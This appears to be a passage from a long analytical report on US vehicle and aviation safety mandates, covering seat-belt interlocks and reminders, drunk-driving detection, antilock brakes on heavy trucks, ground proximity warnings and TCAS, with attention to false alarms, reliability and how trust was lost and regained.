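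Americans later accepted a different form of compulsion. States began requiring people to wear belts in the 1980s, and by 1992 these laws covered 93% of the population. Observed belt use rose from about 14% in 1984 to 75% in 2002, largely because of the laws and well-publicised enforcement. But a belt law is less intrusive than an interlock, because it does not stop an unbelted driver from moving a car in the driveway, and in most states at that time the police could ticket an unbelted driver only after stopping them for something else.

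The interlock also arrived when most Americans did not wear seat belts. Drivers who always buckle up before starting the engine would hardly notice a reliable interlock, but in 1973 even a perfect one would have annoyed most drivers on almost every trip. Congress would probably have ended the requirement even if the sensors had worked well, though perhaps more slowly and by a smaller margin.

### Fifty years of seat-belt reminders

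The 1974 law restricted reminders as well as interlocks, partly for reasons unrelated to the interlock. Many people disliked the buzzer itself, and in Robertson's counts it barely raised belt use in 1972 models. Congress could fairly conclude that the existing buzzer wasn't worth the annoyance. But the law's eight-second limit also prevented NHTSA from requiring any better buzzer engineers might design later.

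The clearest evidence of spillover dates from 25 years after the ban. In 1998 two petitioners asked NHTSA to require stronger reminders, such as lights that stayed on, intermittent sounds, and devices that switched off the radio or air conditioning. They argued that the interlock was no longer relevant because belts were more comfortable and far more people wore them. According to the Transportation Research Board, NHTSA refused in 1999 because it was unsure of the safety benefits and doubted that the public would accept the devices, partly because of public resistance to the interlock. The agency also lacked the authority to require sounds longer than eight seconds, but that limit did not apply to lights.

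By then Ford had developed a stronger reminder, the BeltMinder, which it introduced on 2000 models. It flashed and chimed intermittently for up to five minutes. In observations at two locations in Oklahoma, belt use was about 5 percentage points higher in Fords with the BeltMinder than in recent Fords without it. NHTSA estimated that each additional percentage point of belt use saved 250 lives a year, so the same gain nationwide would have saved about 1,250 lives a year. Two locations in one state are limited evidence for a national figure, but the result suggests that the lack of a good reminder had led to many deaths.

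Other carmakers followed, though some were still nervous. At least one was developing a more aggressive reminder for Europe and a milder one for the United States, partly because regulations differed and possibly because it feared American customers would object. The interlock may not have caused this difference, since belt use was already 90% to 95% in several northern European countries and a persistent chime would have bothered far fewer drivers there.

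The 2004 committee recommended that Congress lift the eight-second limit and keep the ban on requiring interlocks, but review the ban in 2008. Nearly two thirds of people who wore belts only some of the time had told NHTSA's interviewers that the new reminders were acceptable. In 2012 Congress repealed the limit and ordered NHTSA to begin work on a rule for rear-seat warnings, but it left the 1974 ban on requiring interlocks in place. The U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts* still prohibits NHTSA from requiring a device that stops a car from starting or running because someone is unbelted.

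By the time NHTSA issued its new rule in January 2025, most carmakers had gone well beyond the old minimum, which for the driver's seat had not changed since 1974. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025), about 93% of 2022 models sounded a warning for at least 90 seconds if someone in front was unbelted, but only 47% had any warning for the rear seats. The new rule requires a sound lasting at least 30 seconds when a trip starts with someone in front unbelted, and then a sound that continues whenever the car is moving at 10 km/h (about 6 mph) or more until that person buckles up. It also requires a light showing the driver which or how many rear belts are in use, and a warning if a rear passenger unbuckles during the trip.

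NHTSA expects the stronger front-seat warnings to prevent about 22 deaths a year. This is far below the 1,250 implied by the early BeltMinder results, partly because most new cars already have long reminders and about 92% of people in front seats now wear belts.

Carmakers originally had until September 2026 to comply for the front seats and September 2027 for the rear. In April 2026, after carmakers asked for more time to redesign instrument panels and test software, NHTSA issued an interim rule with the same title that moved both dates to September 1, 2028. The agency took comments until May 21, 2026, and planned to publish a final version afterwards.

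The interlock's influence on consumers therefore seems to have faded well before its influence on the rules. Drivers were accepting long reminders in the early 2000s, but the eight-second limit lasted 38 years. The new rule came about 12 years after the limit was repealed, a delay that the limit cannot directly explain. Reminders have not persuaded everyone to buckle up. About 10,000 unbelted people still die in American car crashes each year, roughly half of all vehicle occupants killed, and The Wall Street Journal's *The Deadly Problem the Car Industry Can’t Solve* (2026) reports that this number has barely changed in more than a decade.

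### The dispute over drunk-driving detection

In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require another device that could stop a car. The law, the HALT Drunk Driving Act, calls for technology that detects an impaired driver without any action by the driver and then prevents or limits driving. NHTSA had until November 2024 to issue the rule, with a possible extension of up to three years. As of October 2026 it had not formally proposed one, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), an opinion article critical of the plan.

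NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, gives accuracy as a main reason for the delay. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and the report estimates that even a device with 99.9% accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of errors each year. That range looks too low, since 0.1% of 227 billion is 227 million.

Most of those errors would affect sober drivers, because few trips involve drunk driving. The report cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about one for every 1,800 trips. If the device were right 99.9% of the time for both drunk and sober drivers, it would correctly flag about 127 million trips and wrongly flag about 227 million, so nearly two thirds of its flags would be wrong. NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come close to 99.9% accuracy.

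Opponents call the device a "kill switch". They object on privacy and due process grounds, according to CBT News' *House rejects GOP bid to block anti-drunken driving technology in new vehicles*. Some also doubt its accuracy. The Reason Foundation's *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn’t ready* argues that Congress has required a technology that does not yet exist. In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against blocking money for the rule. In June the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 for a spending bill that would block it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). Under the committee's amendment the government "may study" the technology instead, according to Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026), which supports the rule.

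The seat-belt interlock does not seem to be central to the dispute over drunk-driving detection, despite the obvious parallel with 1974. NHTSA's report never mentions the interlock, although it lists consumer acceptance among the problems the agency still has to solve. What remains of the 1974 ban covers only seat-belt interlocks, so it does not prevent NHTSA from requiring drunk-driving detection. The old backlash also did not stop Congress from ordering the technology in 2021.

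Americans have not rejected every device that can keep a car from starting. Many states require convicted drunk drivers to install an interlock that tests their breath, and NHTSA considers these devices effective. They affect only people convicted of drunk driving, whereas the proposed technology would check every driver on every trip. Streetsblog USA (2024) reports that some experts who support the new technology want NHTSA to phase it in, which they hope would give the agency time to correct misinformation about it.

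## Antilock brakes on heavy trucks, 1975 to 1999

While Congress was banning the seat-belt interlock requirement, NHTSA was preparing a rule that led truck makers to install another immature device, the antilock brake. Its failures were more dangerous than the interlock's, because a truck whose antilock unit failed could be harder to control than an older truck without one. A federal court struck down the main parts of the rule in 1978. American production of antilock brakes almost stopped, and no new requirement took effect until 1997.

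### How wheels lock and how antilock brakes prevent it

A braked tyre grips best while it is still turning. Wheel slip is the percentage by which a braked wheel turns more slowly than a freely rolling one. At 100% slip, the wheel is locked and the tyre slides. Braking force peaks at about 10% to 20% slip and then declines, especially on wet roads, according to NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995), the rule that brought antilock brakes back.

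Sideways grip, which lets a vehicle steer and keeps its back end in line, falls much further. In an NHTSA example, a vehicle brakes in a turn, locking its rear wheels and bringing the front ones to 20% slip. The front tyres' maximum sideways force drops from 55% to 25% of the weight on them, and the rear tyres' drops from 45% to 3%. The front then has about eight times as much sideways grip as the rear, and the vehicle spins.

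Heavy trucks lock their wheels more easily than cars do. A loaded truck can weigh more than three times as much as an empty one, while for a car the ratio is usually 1.5 or less. Truck brakes have to stop a full load, so they are far too strong for an empty truck. Even light pressure on the pedal can lock an empty truck's wheels on a slippery road.

If the front wheels lock, the driver can't steer, but the truck stays stable and keeps going straight. If the trailer's wheels lock, the trailer swings outwards, often slowly enough for the driver to ease off the brakes and recover. The worst case is when the drive wheels at the back of the tractor lock. The tractor, which is the unit that pulls the trailer, then swings round and folds against the trailer, usually too fast for the driver to stop it. This is called jackknifing. NHTSA estimated that 10% to 15% of crashes involving tractor-trailers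 and similar combinations included a jackknife or other loss of control caused by braking.

An antilock brake repeatedly releases and reapplies the brake pressure. A sensor measures the wheel's speed, and a small computer compares it with an estimate of the truck's speed. When the wheel slows too sharply, the computer opens a valve that lets air out of the brake. The wheel picks up speed, the valve restores the pressure, and the cycle repeats until the truck stops or the driver releases the pedal. The system never applies more pressure than the driver calls for with the pedal.

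### Stronger brakes that depended on a new device

The rule, Standard No. 121, took effect for trucks in March 1975. It required a truck travelling at 60 mph to stop within a set distance, inside a 12-foot lane, without locking any wheel for more than a moment. NHTSA said it was not requiring antilock brakes, but in practice manufacturers had no other way to comply, as Judge Ely concluded in *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the appeals court ruling on the standard.

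The required stopping distance was much shorter than many large trucks could achieve, so manufacturers also had to fit stronger brakes, especially on the front axles of short tractors. One manufacturer told NHTSA that it had to introduce 40,000 new part numbers.

Unlike most safety devices, an antilock unit that failed on a 1975 truck could leave the driver worse off than in an older truck, because the truck still had its powerful new front brakes and nothing to keep them from locking. In a hard stop, it could lose its steering or pull to one side. It could also be badly matched to an older trailer, because its brakes came on much harder and with different timing. General Motors warned NHTSA that a failed antilock system could lead to a complete loss of control.

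NHTSA gradually raised the maximum stopping distance from about 217 feet in its first proposal to 293 feet in March 1976. The longer distance let manufacturers fit gentler front brakes, but the rule had already applied to trucks for a year.

### Failures on the road

Consolidated Freightways, a large trucking company, spot-checked its trailers and told a public hearing in October 1975 that 65% of the antilock units were malfunctioning. It checked again in March 1976 at the request of a House subcommittee and found that 48% were malfunctioning. General Motors found that 59% of the units it checked were not working. According to the ruling, the General Motors figure comes from an April 1974 letter, so NHTSA apparently had it almost a year before the rule took effect for trucks.

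These checks suggest a very high failure rate, although they covered few vehicles and Consolidated Freightways, as a buyer, had reason to complain. Other evidence supported this finding. Many units were faulty on delivery or soon afterwards. Radio interference could make a unit release the brakes repeatedly during a stop, draining the air pressure the truck needed to brake. By late 1975, manufacturers had reported eight safety defects and begun recalls.

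The antilock warning light was supposed to tell drivers when the system failed, but sometimes it stayed dark after a failure, and sometimes it flashed continuously. Some drivers and fleet managers disconnected the flashing light, so it could not alert them to a real fault. Greyhound disconnected the antilock units themselves when its new buses arrived. NHTSA then suspended the standard for buses for a year because of what it called erratic behaviour by their antilock equipment.

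NHTSA had little evidence of its own about the reliability of vehicles with the new components. Its lawyers admitted in court that it had not tested their reliability before the rule took effect, apart from work covered in a 1971 University of Michigan report that did not include stops at the higher speeds. Afterwards it tested three tractor-trailers. It relied mainly on assurances from some manufacturers and on the absence of reported crashes caused by antilock brakes.

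The lack of reported crashes was some evidence that the new trucks were not more dangerous, since neither side could show that they were crashing more. But they do not seem to have been much safer either. *Fleet Accident Evaluation of FMVSS (Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard) 121* (Campbell and Carsten, 1981) compared crash rates in 1976 to 1978 for trucks built before and after the standard and found no evidence of a substantial safety benefit. Antilock units added $1,200 to $1,500 to the price of a truck, so buyers who thought they were not worth the money were probably right.

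### The ruling and the collapse in production

PACCAR, which builds Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, had sued NHTSA in January 1975 together with the American Trucking Associations, the main trade group for trucking companies, and a group of truck equipment firms. They therefore opposed the standard before most of the failures on the road occurred. They argued that it was costly and unnecessary as well as unreliable.

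In April 1978 the court ruled against NHTSA, calling the standard "neither reasonable nor practicable at the time it was put into effect". It struck down the 60 mph stopping distances, which removed the practical need for antilock brakes. But the court rejected the claim that trucks did not need better brakes, and it accepted that antilock devices would improve safety once engineers had perfected them. Ely wrote that NHTSA could issue a new requirement, but only with better evidence that trucks with antilock brakes were safe and reliable in actual use.

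American manufacturers then stopped developing and producing the devices for heavy vehicles. A-C Sparkplug had made about 180,000 antilock units a year before the ruling, but by 1984 it was making about 500. About a dozen companies had lined up to supply the market in 1975, according to *As Easy as ABS* (2000), an article in the trade magazine Roads & Bridges. Only three groups, all with German partners, were left when the requirement returned.

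### Europe kept developing the technology

European manufacturers did not have to recover from a failed mandate. The German companies Daimler-Benz and WABCO developed antilock brakes for several years and then offered them as an option, as Göhring describes in *Reliability of Daimler-Benz/WABCO Anti-Lock Systems*. Sales rose steadily. Because the brakes were optional, early faults would have affected only customers who had chosen to pay for them.

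Adoption was still slow. In a 1987 study, NHTSA estimated that only 4.5% of trucks and tractors and 5.6% of trailers in Western Europe had antilock brakes. Fleets and manufacturers reported one or two component failures a month for every 1,000 vehicles, but no problems with radio interference. Fleet managers said that drivers liked the brakes.

From October 1991, European countries that had adopted the common standard required antilock brakes on new models of trucks over 16 tonnes, intercity buses over 12 tonnes and trailers over 10 tonnes. The brakes had been optional for years before that, whereas American buyers had to take them when they were first produced in large numbers.

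### The trial that brought antilock brakes back

NHTSA wanted a thorough evaluation before deciding whether to propose another mandate, according to *Electronic Data Acquisition and Analysis for the NHTSA ABS Fleet Evaluation* (1990). In 1988 it began a field trial in ordinary commercial service. Seventeen trucking fleets in six cities ran 200 tractors with antilock brakes for two years each, as Clarke reports in *Reliability, maintainability and durability of heavy truck ABS systems*. Five suppliers each equipped 40 of the tractors. NHTSA also followed 88 tractors without antilock brakes and later added 50 trailers to the trial.

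The 200 tractors covered almost 40 million miles, mostly between 1989 and 1991, and 19 major antilock components failed. That was near the top of the range of 4 to 20 failures that NHTSA had predicted from the European data. The rate was about four failures a month per 1,000 tractors, at least twice what European users had reported, but far better than the results of the 1970s spot checks.

The figure of 19 leaves out most of the trouble fleets had with the devices. Mechanics dealt with 421 antilock problems due to ordinary use, three quarters of which needed only an inspection or adjustment. Many were false alarms from the warning lamp, which occurred 290 times on 88 of the 200 tractors, although no fleet took a truck out of service because of one. In the later trial, 50 trailers had only 15 false alarms, but they covered a tenth of the distance the tractors had, so the rate per mile fell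 by about half. NHTSA took the low count as a sign of great improvement.

Only one of the 421 problems weakened a truck's ordinary brakes. In that case, a faulty valve reduced braking on two of the truck's five axles, but the driver still stopped safely. In every other case, the truck braked as it would have without an antilock system. Maintaining the antilock systems cost about $18,000 in total, or less than a twentieth of a cent per mile.

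A follow-up survey suggests that some of the failures of the 1970s may have come from neglect by owners who had already given up on antilock brakes, although the equipment of that decade was also clearly worse. In the 13 fleets that kept maintaining the systems after the trial, 97% of the original tractors still had working antilock brakes. In three fleets that stopped, two thirds of the systems no longer worked, which is close to the 65% in Consolidated Freightways' first check.

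Congress ordered NHTSA in 1991 to begin work on better truck brakes, and the agency issued its new rule in March 1995. The rule explicitly required antilock brakes and dealt with several of the earlier faults:

| Problem in the 1970s | What had changed by 1995 |
|---|---|
| A failed unit left the truck with brakes that were too strong | New stopping distances did not require such strong brakes |
| Radio interference disabled units | Manufacturers shielded the wiring and improved the electronics |
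| Drivers missed faults or disconnected the warning light | Tractors needed separate lamps in the cab for tractor and trailer faults, and manufacturers could not fit a switch to turn them off |
| NHTSA had almost no reliability data of its own | NHTSA had tracked 200 tractors and 50 trailers |

Tractors, which stood to benefit most, had to comply from March 1997. Trailers, buses and other trucks with air brakes followed in March 1998, and heavy vehicles with hydraulic brakes in March 1999.

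The American Trucking Associations now supported antilock brakes in principle, but it wanted to delay the requirement until the end of 1999 for tractors and 2001 for trailers. It argued that the trial had understated the failures. UPS, one of its members, said that the warning light was already on in 40% of a sample of new antilock-equipped vehicles it had received since 1990. NHTSA replied that UPS had not given the causes, and that similar faults in the trial had mostly been simple wiring and installation mistakes. The complaint was still reasonable, because a badly installed system causes problems for the buyer even if its main components are sound.

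No vehicle or brake manufacturer opposed the requirement outright this time, though several disputed its details. Six of the seven major American truck makers, including PACCAR's two brands, Kenworth and Peterbilt, had already announced that antilock brakes would be standard on at least some 1995 models.

### What the delay cost

NHTSA predicted in 1995 that antilock brakes would prevent 320 to 506 deaths and about 16,000 to 27,000 injuries a year once all heavy vehicles had them. A simple way to estimate the cost of a delay is

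deaths not prevented = years of delay × deaths prevented per year when every vehicle has the device.

This works even though owners replace their trucks gradually, as long as they would have replaced them at the same pace after an earlier rule. Each stage of the changeover then comes the same number of years late.

Almost 19 years passed between the 1978 ruling and the first compliance date in 1997. Counting all of that time as delay assumes that every new truck in 1978 could have had reliable antilock brakes, which is implausible given how badly they were working. Europe required antilock brakes about five and a half years before the United States did, and this gap is a better guide to how much sooner the United States could have acted.

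The predicted benefit was also too high. It rested partly on a review of 177 German crash reports, in which NHTSA engineers judged that antilock brakes would have prevented 8.86% of crashes involving truck-and-trailer combinations. *The Effectiveness of ABS in Heavy Truck Tractors and Trailers* (Allen, 2010) compared real crashes of tractors built before and after the 1997 requirement and found a reduction of only about 3%. The reduction in fatal crashes was about 2%, which was not statistically significant.

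About 4,370 people died in crashes involving heavy trucks and buses in 1992, according to NHTSA's estimates. The agency's forecast therefore implied that antilock brakes would prevent 7% to 12% of such deaths. If the true figure is 2%, they would prevent about 87 a year:

| Length of delay | Deaths, using the 1995 forecast | Deaths, using Allen's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 years (gap with Europe) | 1,800 to 2,800 | About 480 |
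| 19 years (ruling to new rule) | 6,100 to 9,600 | About 1,700 |

The most defensible estimate is about 480 deaths, but it is very uncertain. Allen studied only tractors pulling a trailer, so applying the result to buses and smaller trucks is a guess. The true effect on deaths could be zero. It could also be larger than 2%, because some of the older tractors in the comparison had antilock brakes and some of the newer ones may have had units that no longer worked.

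The evidence is better for crashes in general. A 3% reduction in the 168,000 crashes that involved heavy combination vehicles in 1992 would mean about 5,000 fewer a year, or roughly 28,000 fewer over five and a half years.

Antilock brakes do prevent jackknifing, as engineers intended. In Florida, jackknife crashes were 65% to 76% less common for tractors with antilock brakes, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 121; Air Brake Systems* (2011). But jackknifes are a small part of all truck crashes, and some other kinds seemed to become more common, including fatal crashes in which the truck rear-ended another vehicle. In 2010 William Trescott of Bay City, Texas, cited these results in petitioning NHTSA to drop the requirement or let drivers switch the system off. NHTSA refused because the data as a whole suggested that removing antilock brakes would cause more crashes.

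### The court's share and the share of lost trust

The ruling probably explains most of the immediate collapse in production. Truck owners had been buying antilock brakes because the standard required them, and most would have stopped when the requirement ended even if they had no complaints. European sales give a rough idea of demand without a mandate. At a rate of 4.5%, fewer than 7,000 of the roughly 148,000 tractors that American manufacturers built each year in the mid-1990s would have had antilock brakes. Lost trust may explain why A-C Sparkplug sold only 500 units rather than a few thousand, but it isn't needed to explain the loss of the other 170,000 or so.

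The court left NHTSA free to try again, but the agency waited ten years to begin the trial that the ruling called for. Distrust may have contributed to the delay. Clarke attributes the failure of the 1970s effort partly to truck users' worries about reliability and servicing, and Roads & Bridges describes users who still bore "the scars of 1975" two decades later. The magazine also reports that American suppliers were at first unsure whether antilock brakes would ever return, and that Congress told regulators not to bring them back until someone had redesigned and tested them.

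Buyers' choices are less clear evidence of distrust. When truck makers began offering the new systems as standard equipment, most buyers at one point declined them. Roads & Bridges reports that this made some people doubt whether truckers were willing to help with safety research, but buyers who declined the brakes also got a lower price. NHTSA put the cost at about $857 for a tractor. Most European buyers had also declined antilock brakes when they had the choice.

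Attitudes seem to have improved fairly quickly once the trial results were available. NHTSA published its report on the tractors in 1992, and within about two years most major manufacturers were making antilock brakes standard on some models, though they may have been preparing for a requirement they expected. In Canada, *ABS Fleet Survey* (Girardin and De Santis, 2000) found that operators generally considered antilock brakes reliable and relatively trouble-free, but it covered only 11 fleets, mostly chosen because they already used the brakes.

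This pattern looks more like a fair judgement of an immature tool than lasting spillover. Engineers probably needed much of the 19-year gap anyway, since Europe did not require antilock brakes until 1991. Most of the other five and a half years went to the American trial, the rulemaking and the two years' notice NHTSA gave manufacturers. The ruling made a trial necessary, but NHTSA could have started it sooner.

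The European comparison may understate the damage if the American failure also slowed development of the technology. A-C Sparkplug alone had been making 180,000 units a year, and American suppliers might have fixed the faults earlier if they had kept a market that size. When they returned to the business, they had to rely on European companies for up-to-date experience. But keeping the 1975 standard in force would have been a poor way to preserve the market, because truck owners would have kept paying for units that often did not work. Offering the brakes as an option and running a measured trial, as in Europe, might have kept American engineers working on the problem without putting unreliable brakes on every new truck.

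## Cockpit warning systems that survived frequent false alarms

In 1975, US agencies imposed antilock brakes and another immature device, the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots who are about to fly into the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave airlines until December of that year to install it. The early units gave so many false alarms that the airlines feared pilots would permanently lose confidence in them. But the requirement stayed in place, engineers removed most of the false alarms, and the FAA later extended the rule to smaller aircraft.

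### A warning system without a map

A "controlled flight into terrain" is a crash in which the crew of a sound aircraft flies it into land or water without realising the danger. The early warning system used a radio altimeter to measure the plane's height above the ground directly below, and a computer combined this with the plane's rate of descent and the positions of its landing gear and flaps. It had no map to compare with the plane's position. A light and a "pull up" message came on if the plane was sinking too fast for its height, if the ground was rising quickly towards it, if it lost height after takeoff, or if it was very low and not set up to land. An alert added soon afterwards warned pilots who dropped below the radio beam that leads down to the runway.

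This design made some late warnings and some unnecessary ones unavoidable. The altimeter could not detect a steep ridge ahead until the ground under the plane began to rise. A plane passing safely over a hilltop could also produce much the same readings as one about to hit a slope.

The FAA proposed requiring ground proximity warning systems in September 1974, after several airliners had flown into the ground. On December 1, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. *An Investigation of Reports of Controlled Flight Toward Terrain (CFTT)* (Porter and Loomis, 1981) describes the crash as a watershed that led to the rule. The crash cannot have prompted the proposal, but it may have hastened the deadline, because the final rule gave airlines less time than the FAA first proposed.

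That rule, the FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems* (1974), came out 17 days after the crash. Of the 31 public comments on the proposal, 18 were in favour. Several of the other commenters argued that pilots' instruments already gave enough warning. The FAA agreed that they did as long as crews followed procedures, but pointed out that crews had still been crashing. It did not publish a technical standard for the new device until May 1975, when it also required airlines to log every time someone switched a unit off.

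### Nine months of repairs

By October 1975 the airlines' trade group, the Air Transport Association, expected only 78.5% of its members' planes to have the system by the deadline, and the FAA allowed individual extensions of up to six months. A more serious problem emerged in November. At least two major airlines had switched their systems on early and were getting far too many unwanted warnings. Some sounded during a normal climb after takeoff, and others at cruising altitude or on a correct approach over flat land.

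The association told the FAA that pilots would quickly lose confidence in the system and that regaining it would be practically impossible. It asked that airlines be allowed to fly with the equipment installed but inoperative until September 1, 1976. The FAA agreed within five days. It expected hundreds of unwanted warnings a week if every airline switched the system on, and accepted that these would erode pilots' trust. In the meantime, it could order an airline to run the system to collect reliability data, and it planned to withdraw the permission for each type of aircraft once engineers had solved that type's problems.

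The FAA also asked the expert committee behind the technical standard to meet again, because it had concluded that a major cause of the unwanted warnings was the standard's use of the same thresholds for every aircraft. In May 1976 the committee adopted new optional thresholds for two kinds of warning and required each warning to stop once the plane had left the danger zone. Pilots who landed with an approved but unusual flap setting could now silence the flap warning alone instead of having to turn off the whole system. In August, the FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning-Glide Slope Deviation Alerting System* (1976) adopted the new standard, declared that false warnings were no longer a problem and refused any further extension. All major airlines had complied by the end of the year, according to a copy of the FAA's chronology in Aireform's *This Day in FAA History*.

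### How often the alarms were wrong

The FAA's declaration was premature. Porter and Loomis searched more than 23,000 reports that pilots and controllers had filed with a new national incident reporting system between July 1976 and October 1980. They found 258 about the danger of hitting the ground or an obstacle, and 29 of those were complaints about a false or inappropriate alarm. Some of these alarms came from a separate system that uses radar to alert controllers when a plane is too low.

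The same files contain good evidence that the alarms were worth having. In 18 serious incidents, one of the two systems gave the first warning, and in six of these it was apparently the only warning before a probable disaster. One crew was flying at an assigned altitude of 11,000 feet when the cockpit alarm sounded. Unusually low air pressure had made their altimeter read 1,400 feet too high, and the plane came within 800 feet of the ground before it began to climb.

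*The Operation of Ground Proximity Warning Systems (GPWS)* (1995), from Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, covers 113 warnings that crews reported between April and December 1994. The crews classed 66 as nuisances, 21 as technical faults and 26 as genuine, so about 77% were unwanted, though the bureau thought some of the nuisance warnings were valid. Crews took no action after 51 of the 113 warnings, mostly because they could see the ground, and the bureau concluded that they tended to look outside before reacting. Looking first is reasonable in clear daylight, when most of these warnings occurred, but dangerous in cloud or at night.

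Twenty-seven of the Australian warnings involved one runway at Canberra, where the approach crosses a mountain range. Cairns had fewer warnings than the bureau expected, possibly because planners had recently moved the arrival routes away from high ground. Rerouting aircraft can therefore prevent some false alarms without any change to the device.

By the mid-2000s most airliners had a newer version with a terrain map. The trade publication FlightGlobal reported the UK regulator's estimate that British crews could expect about 26 alerts per million flights, with false alerts seven times as common as genuine ones. Honeywell, the main manufacturer, estimated as many as 60 per million. At those rates, a pilot making 500 flights a year would get one alert every 33 to 77 years.

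So roughly seven alerts in eight were still false, a higher share than the Australian crews had reported, but pilots heard them much less often. If US airlines were making about 100,000 flights a week in 1975, even 200 unwanted warnings a week would be 2,000 per million flights, more than thirty times Honeywell's later figure. Very few flights are about to hit the ground, so most alarms will be false even with an excellent detector, but pilots apparently tolerate false alarms if they are rare.

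### Accidents in which distrust may have cost lives

On the night of May 8, 1978, a National Airlines Boeing 727 came down in a bay short of the runway at Pensacola, Florida, and three passengers drowned. The ground proximity warning had sounded for nine seconds before the flight engineer switched it off without the captain's knowledge, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 727-235 N4744, Monday 8 May 1978*. The captain thought the alarm was about his rate of descent, so he descended more slowly instead of climbing. In 1974 the FAA had rejected a suggestion to let crews mute the warning, because silence might make them think the danger had passed.

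An FAA manager later blamed the Pensacola crash on pilots' loss of confidence in the system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1978), which investigated the accident, instead listed switching off the alarm among several failings in what it called an unprofessional approach. In a follow-up letter, the NTSB (1979) wrote that the captain and first officer had tried to work out what the warning meant. The device used the same two words for every danger, which could have confused even a crew that trusted it.

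In the worst case, in February 1989, a chartered Boeing 707 hit a ridge in the Azores, killing all 144 people on board. Its early-model warning system sounded only six and a half seconds before impact, and the crew apparently did not react at once. They needed to climb only about 100 feet to clear the ridge. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1992) calculated that a newer model, which took airspeed into account, could have warned them up to 28 seconds before impact.

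Distrust is hard to prove in any one crash, but the pilots' association AOPA said in 1997 that pilots tended to ignore an alert until they had confirmed it themselves, because early units had given so many false warnings. In a typical crash the alarm sounded for less than ten seconds, and the average pilot took about five and a half seconds to react.

Responses later became quicker. Darby (2012) reports that pilots with the newer system most often responded within two seconds, whatever the type of alert. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but together they suggest that trust recovered. It did not recover everywhere. The International Air Transport Association examined 51 accidents and incidents and found an inadequate response to the warning in 47% of them.

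### The terrain database

The 1976 standard stayed in force for more than 15 years, although manufacturers had developed much better units. In 1979 the NTSB asked for spoken messages that identified the danger, such as "sink rate" or "terrain", which at least one manufacturer already offered. The FAA replied in 1987 that the existing rules were adequate. Many airliners were therefore still flying with units that met only the minimum standard when the NTSB wrote again in 1992.

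By then Don Bateman, the engineer who had led work on the original system, was developing one that compared the plane's position with digital maps of the world's terrain. It could warn of a mountain ahead before the ground below the plane began to rise. Two studies for the FAA found that this system could have prevented 95% to 100% of the accidents they analysed, according to *Terrain Awareness Warning System (TAWS)*. In March 2000, the FAA issued a rule requiring it.

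Crashes into terrain have become much rarer. Flight Safety Australia's *Don Bateman* puts the rate for scheduled airlines at 1.5 per million departures when Bateman began work in the 1960s and 0.15 by 2015. Other improvements contributed, including radar-based alerts for controllers, which were introduced at about the same time as the first cockpit units. But an early study by Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, found signs of a fall only in the United States, not worldwide. It suggested that the reason was that some countries did not follow the international standards for the equipment.

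The evidence for the newer terrain warning system is stronger. *Return of the Killers* (Burin, 2006) reported that all five commercial jets that crashed into terrain in 2005 were among the 8% of the world fleet without it. If the system made no difference, the chance of all five coming from that group would be about one in 300,000. Airlines without the system probably also had older planes and weaker training, so it probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

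### Collision alerts from 1990

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) had a similar start. It uses radio signals from other aircraft to estimate their paths and warns the pilot of nearby traffic. If another plane keeps closing in, it issues an instruction to climb or descend. In 1987 Congress required TCAS on airliners with more than 30 passenger seats by the end of 1991, and it later let the FAA extend the deadline to 1993.

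The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, considered the ground proximity warning system the closest precedent for TCAS, a collision warning system. Its report *Implementing TCAS* acknowledged the ground proximity system's false alarms in 1975 but concluded that the safety benefits had outweighed them. Those early problems had evidently not turned Congress against TCAS.

Pilots were soon getting alerts about "phantom" planes that did not exist. The makers traced these to a logic error in one version and corrected it. Other unnecessary alerts were harder to eliminate because TCAS had no information about what controllers had told other pilots. If a plane was climbing towards another but had orders to level off safely below it, TCAS still issued an alert to take evasive action. About 2,400 pilots and 1,700 controllers answered FAA questionnaires between June 1990 and October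 1991. *Users Differ in Views of Collision Avoidance System and Cite Problems* (1992), a General Accounting Office report, counted 359 unnecessary alerts in their answers, along with 86 reports of pilots straying more than 1,000 feet from their altitude. A contractor checked 23 of those 86 reports and found that only six of the deviations exceeded 1,000 feet.

Some pilots told the GAO that they switched TCAS off to avoid the alerts. The controllers' union wanted pilots to use only the traffic warnings until the FAA had fixed the rest of the system. The pilots' union said that its members liked TCAS more as they gained experience with it and would revolt if anyone removed it.

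To reduce false alerts, the FAA wanted TCAS to wait longer before sounding, which cut the warning time at low altitude by a fifth to a quarter. Two of the three manufacturers did not plan to adopt the change, because their airline customers did not think the false alerts were serious enough to justify the extra risk. The FAA then agreed to let a committee of pilots, controllers and manufacturers examine its tests first. By the end of 1994 every unit had new software, and the FAA's programme manager estimated that unnecessary alerts had fallen by 50% to 70%, according to FlightGlobal.

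Pilots' misplaced trust in controllers also caused problems. In March 1992, two Northwest Airlines planes came within 0.3 miles of each other near Detroit. One captain received a TCAS command to descend but thought a controller's instruction to climb took precedence. The other crew was climbing in response to its own TCAS command. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1993) concluded that the planes came closer than they would have without TCAS and called for better training.

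Changes to TCAS software continued for years. Version 7.1 replaced the confusing instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", according to Flight Safety Foundation. The FAA also proposed requiring fixes to units on about 7,000 airliners after one unit lost track of nearby planes during a test flight, according to AVweb's *Some TCAS Units Miss Traffic, FAA Says*.

### Why regulators and pilots kept the alarms

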